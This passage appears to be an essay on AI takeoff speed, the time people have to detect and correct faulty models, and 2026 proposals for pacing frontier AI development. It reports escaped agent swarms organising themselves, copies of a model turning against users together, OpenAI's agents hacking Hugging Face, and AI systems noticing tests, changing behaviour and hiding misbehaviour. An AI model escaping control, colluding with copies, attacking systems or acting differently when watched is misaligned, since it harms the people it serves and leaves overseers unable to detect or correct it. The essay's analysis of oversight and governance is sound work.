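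Copies with identical weights may still have different goals, because each has its own instructions and memory of what it has done. The swarms that escaped in 2026 had to organise themselves. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe agents that debated, put pressure on one another and chose leaders, but also made sacrifices for the group. These swarms seem more like a political movement than a single mind, though political movements can also seize power.

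Copies do have advantages over human conspirators. They can predict one another unusually well, and a flaw in their training may affect all of them at once, so a million copies could turn against their users on the same day without communicating. A company could test for this by giving some copies evidence that others were breaking the rules and seeing how many reported it. The test would be most informative if the copies could not tell it was a test, but Christiano warns that AI systems already notice when people are testing them and change their behaviour.

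## How takeoff speed changes warning and response

People would have a better chance of exposing a plot among AI copies, or correcting any other serious fault, if the takeoff lasted months instead of days, because they could have more time to find the problem. How sudden a takeoff feels also depends on how many intermediate systems people can observe, how long they have to correct mistakes before the next system arrives, and whether anyone outside the company can see the gains.

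### Time to correct mistakes

Suppose a company builds eight models on the way to superintelligence, each somewhat better than the last, and needs 11 weeks to find and fix a serious fault in any of them. If the models come three months apart, the takeoff lasts two years, and the company can fix each model before the next one is ready. If they come a week apart, the company has superintelligence after eight weeks, before it can fix even the first model. The takeoff is equally continuous in both cases, but in the second nobody has time to learn from the intermediate systems.

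*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by compressing the events of 1925–2025 into ten years. On that timescale, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

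AI would speed up technology without speeding up people, elections or court cases. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, history might turn out much the same. Without that, a century of progress in a decade would be more like a century with all the same inventions in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. For a takeoff that packs ten years of progress into three months, the equivalent is 25 minutes a day.

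### Why a smooth rise can look like a jump

Suppose a company builds a new model every month and releases every sixth one. As in *AI 2027*, only the company's researchers see the models in between. At first each model is 20% better than the last on some scale, so each release is about three times as good as the one before. Then AI speeds up the company's research until each monthly model is 50% better, and the next release is about eleven times as good as its predecessor. If the company instead waited a year before its next release, that release would be about 130 times as good.

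In the fast takeoff that Cotra describes, AI improves itself for months before physical technology changes much. Outsiders watching the wider economy for signs, such as better batteries and robots, would therefore get little warning.

Independent evaluators can see more than the public, but they may see it late. On 5 November, METR published its doubts about whether Anthropic's models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, were still below the early warning threshold. The public also saw less than the evaluators, since only the private version of Anthropic's August risk report called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible, according to Brinsa. At today's pace, this difference is minor. If the speed-up were doubling every month, a four-month-old figure would be sixteen times too low.

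Better data would help, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes 14 measures for companies to track, such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. Chan, Padarath and colleagues worry about an "oversight gap" between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more work to check, and each decision matters more when the next model could be a much larger advance over the last. But AI agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor the agents around the clock, which human researchers would not accept.

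Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments confidentially. Quarterly reports would give a government eight sets of figures during a two-year takeoff but only one during a three-month takeoff.

### Which responses fit into which takeoff

Three figures from 2026 give an idea of how fast people can respond. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

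The table shows whether each would fit within takeoffs of different lengths if it began on the first day. It also includes a shorter waiting period that Anthropic has promised to try.

| Response | Time | One-week takeoff | Three-month takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | 14 days | Does not fit | Fits six times | Fits 52 times |
| METR's assessment | 11 weeks | Does not fit | Fits once, with two weeks left to act | Fits nine times |
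| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60–90 days | Does not fit | Fits once | Fits eight to twelve times |
| UN framework | One year | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits, with a year left to apply it |

It is optimistic to assume that METR would start its assessment on the first day. If people took three weeks to notice a three-month takeoff, METR would finish a week after the takeoff ended. Someone would then still have to act on the findings. The UN framework would take even longer to have any effect. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes a possible starting point as agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Countries would then have to put those rules into practice.

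Waiting periods work differently, because they can make the takeoff longer. If a 60-day wait were already law, AI could not go through a series of models in a week, each building a much better one. But the wait would not prevent a single leap like Sable's in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. It also might not cover a long series of small improvements, since Amodei's rule is for models with "significantly greater capabilities".

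In a one-week takeoff, people could use only the measures they had already prepared. The quickest is for the company developing the AI to stop on its own. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This measure works only if the company notices the danger and is willing to stop.

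In September, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers called on governments to prepare ways to pause or slow automated AI research. Their white paper, which Olson (2026) describes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, includes a scenario where a year of advances takes weeks. They write that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close", but they also say that one is far from certain.

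### Is a slower takeoff safer?

The main argument for a slower takeoff is that people could use the time to make AI safer. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study the behaviour that worries them. Society would also have longer to adapt. Cotra suggests people might get a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before they had to deal with technology from 2200.

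A fast takeoff could also speed up safety research, since AI would do much of it. If capabilities and safety research both became ten times faster, safety might keep up. Chan and colleagues doubt this would happen automatically, because progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, especially if an AI hides its misbehaviour.

Extra time also doesn't help if nobody acts on what researchers learn. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) treats the ability to restrain AI development as a separate requirement, alongside better safety methods and better estimates of risk. A company could discover a serious problem two years before superintelligence and still keep developing its system because its rivals had not stopped.

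The dragon analogy is a reply to this argument, since even a slow takeoff ends with a step that people can attempt only once. Amodei's comparison with bacteria partly supports that reply. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they might also learn little about superintelligence from the models of 2026.

But people can improve their odds of success even if they get only one attempt. If two years of research cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 20%, the wait would be well worth it. A longer takeoff also gives people more opportunities to decide to delay the last step.

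### Losing control without a sudden event

A slow takeoff has its own danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, this reason to serve people weakens.

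A company that keeps its human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster, so both end up relying on AI. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to ordinary citizens. These changes can reinforce one another, for instance if the companies use their wealth to influence laws that might have protected people's role.

Suppose that taxes on people's work provide 60% of a government's revenue, and that this share falls by three percentage points a year. No single budget would look alarming, but after 18 years the share would be 6%. By then the government could manage without people's work, so citizens could find it very hard to regain their influence. Their loss of influence might become irreversible in a year when nothing unusual happened.

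Two decades are enough time to pass almost any law or treaty, but people may never agree that there is an emergency. Citizens start with votes, property and control of the police and army, and they could use these to keep a share of AI's profits or reserve some decisions for people. A slower takeoff makes a sudden seizure of power easier to prevent, but it protects people from a gradual loss of control only if they pass such rules while they still have the influence to do so.

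### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter would help only if there were time to build these tools before AI progress became too fast.

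Pacing means controlling when AI above a certain capability level is developed (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Amodei's November plan would do this mainly through the 60-to-90-day wait, which a government agency could extend. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

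Amodei seems to have a takeoff of months to a few years in mind. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. Yet he considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

The AI Futures Project expects a takeoff that lasts months and could begin in 2027, and it wants stronger measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move most of their computing power from improving AI to serving customers and safety research. They think this might gain a year, which would be too short to prevent a takeover, so they want governments to use that time to agree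 on something more lasting.

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes one such plan. Countries would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Takeoff in which it could help |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Two weeks to SAR, four weeks to TED-AI, 37 days to superintelligence | Months or longer, through a series of models |
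| 60–90 day wait | About two months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI; 126 days to superintelligence with a 60-day wait | Months or longer, through a series of models |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Two or three days to dangerous capabilities | Little help at any speed |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research from January 2027 | About a year | Months, if the cap comes first |
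| *AI 2040* plan | Superintelligence not before 2040 | Any speed, if countries agree before it starts |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Lifland estimated the delays to SAR and TED-AI, generously assuming that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

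The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use. If that model makes research four times as fast and the new one would make it five times as fast, research runs at 80% of the speed the new one would allow, so a 60-day wait delays progress by only 12 days. If the models instead made research 10 and 50 times as fast, the same wait would delay progress by 48 days. A wait therefore slows AI progress most when each model is much better than the last.

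The wait lengthens each round of improvement without making the gains smaller, so it is more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's nuclear reactor than a control rod. According to Gould and Bostock, "control rod" is Amodei's term for it.

By these estimates, Amodei's proposal would delay superintelligence by much less than the extra year or two he wants. A 14-day wait delays it by 2.6 times the length of the wait, and a 60-day wait by 2.1 times. If this ratio keeps falling as waits get longer, gaining a year would take a wait of at least six months.

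### Objections to slowing down

Some critics think Amodei's measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six model generations would gain at most 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts but does not show that careful work can make the risks acceptable. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

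Competition makes longer delays difficult. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone may fall behind. Anthropic has therefore adopted the 14-day wait on its own but wants the longer one to apply to everyone. Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should delay regardless of what its rivals do. Delaying alone would gain little time if a rival were only weeks behind, though it might persuade governments that the danger was real.

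The same problem exists between countries. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland accepts that the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants, but takes this as a reason to seek an agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would want American companies to resume work as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This effect would shrink if Chinese companies relied more on their own research.

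In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress only to resume it later from a worse position. He finds an adjustable speed limit more promising, but complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

Any such limit also needs checking, since a company could secretly use a new model on unmonitored chips. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) therefore recommends starting with audited reports of how companies use their computing power. Companies would log every job and classify it by purpose. Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to separate from other work, because some safety research also makes AI more capable.

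The politics may take longer than the technical work. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats, whose leaders support AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they could still face resistance from the White House. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, the new Congress would have at most a year to pass a law first.
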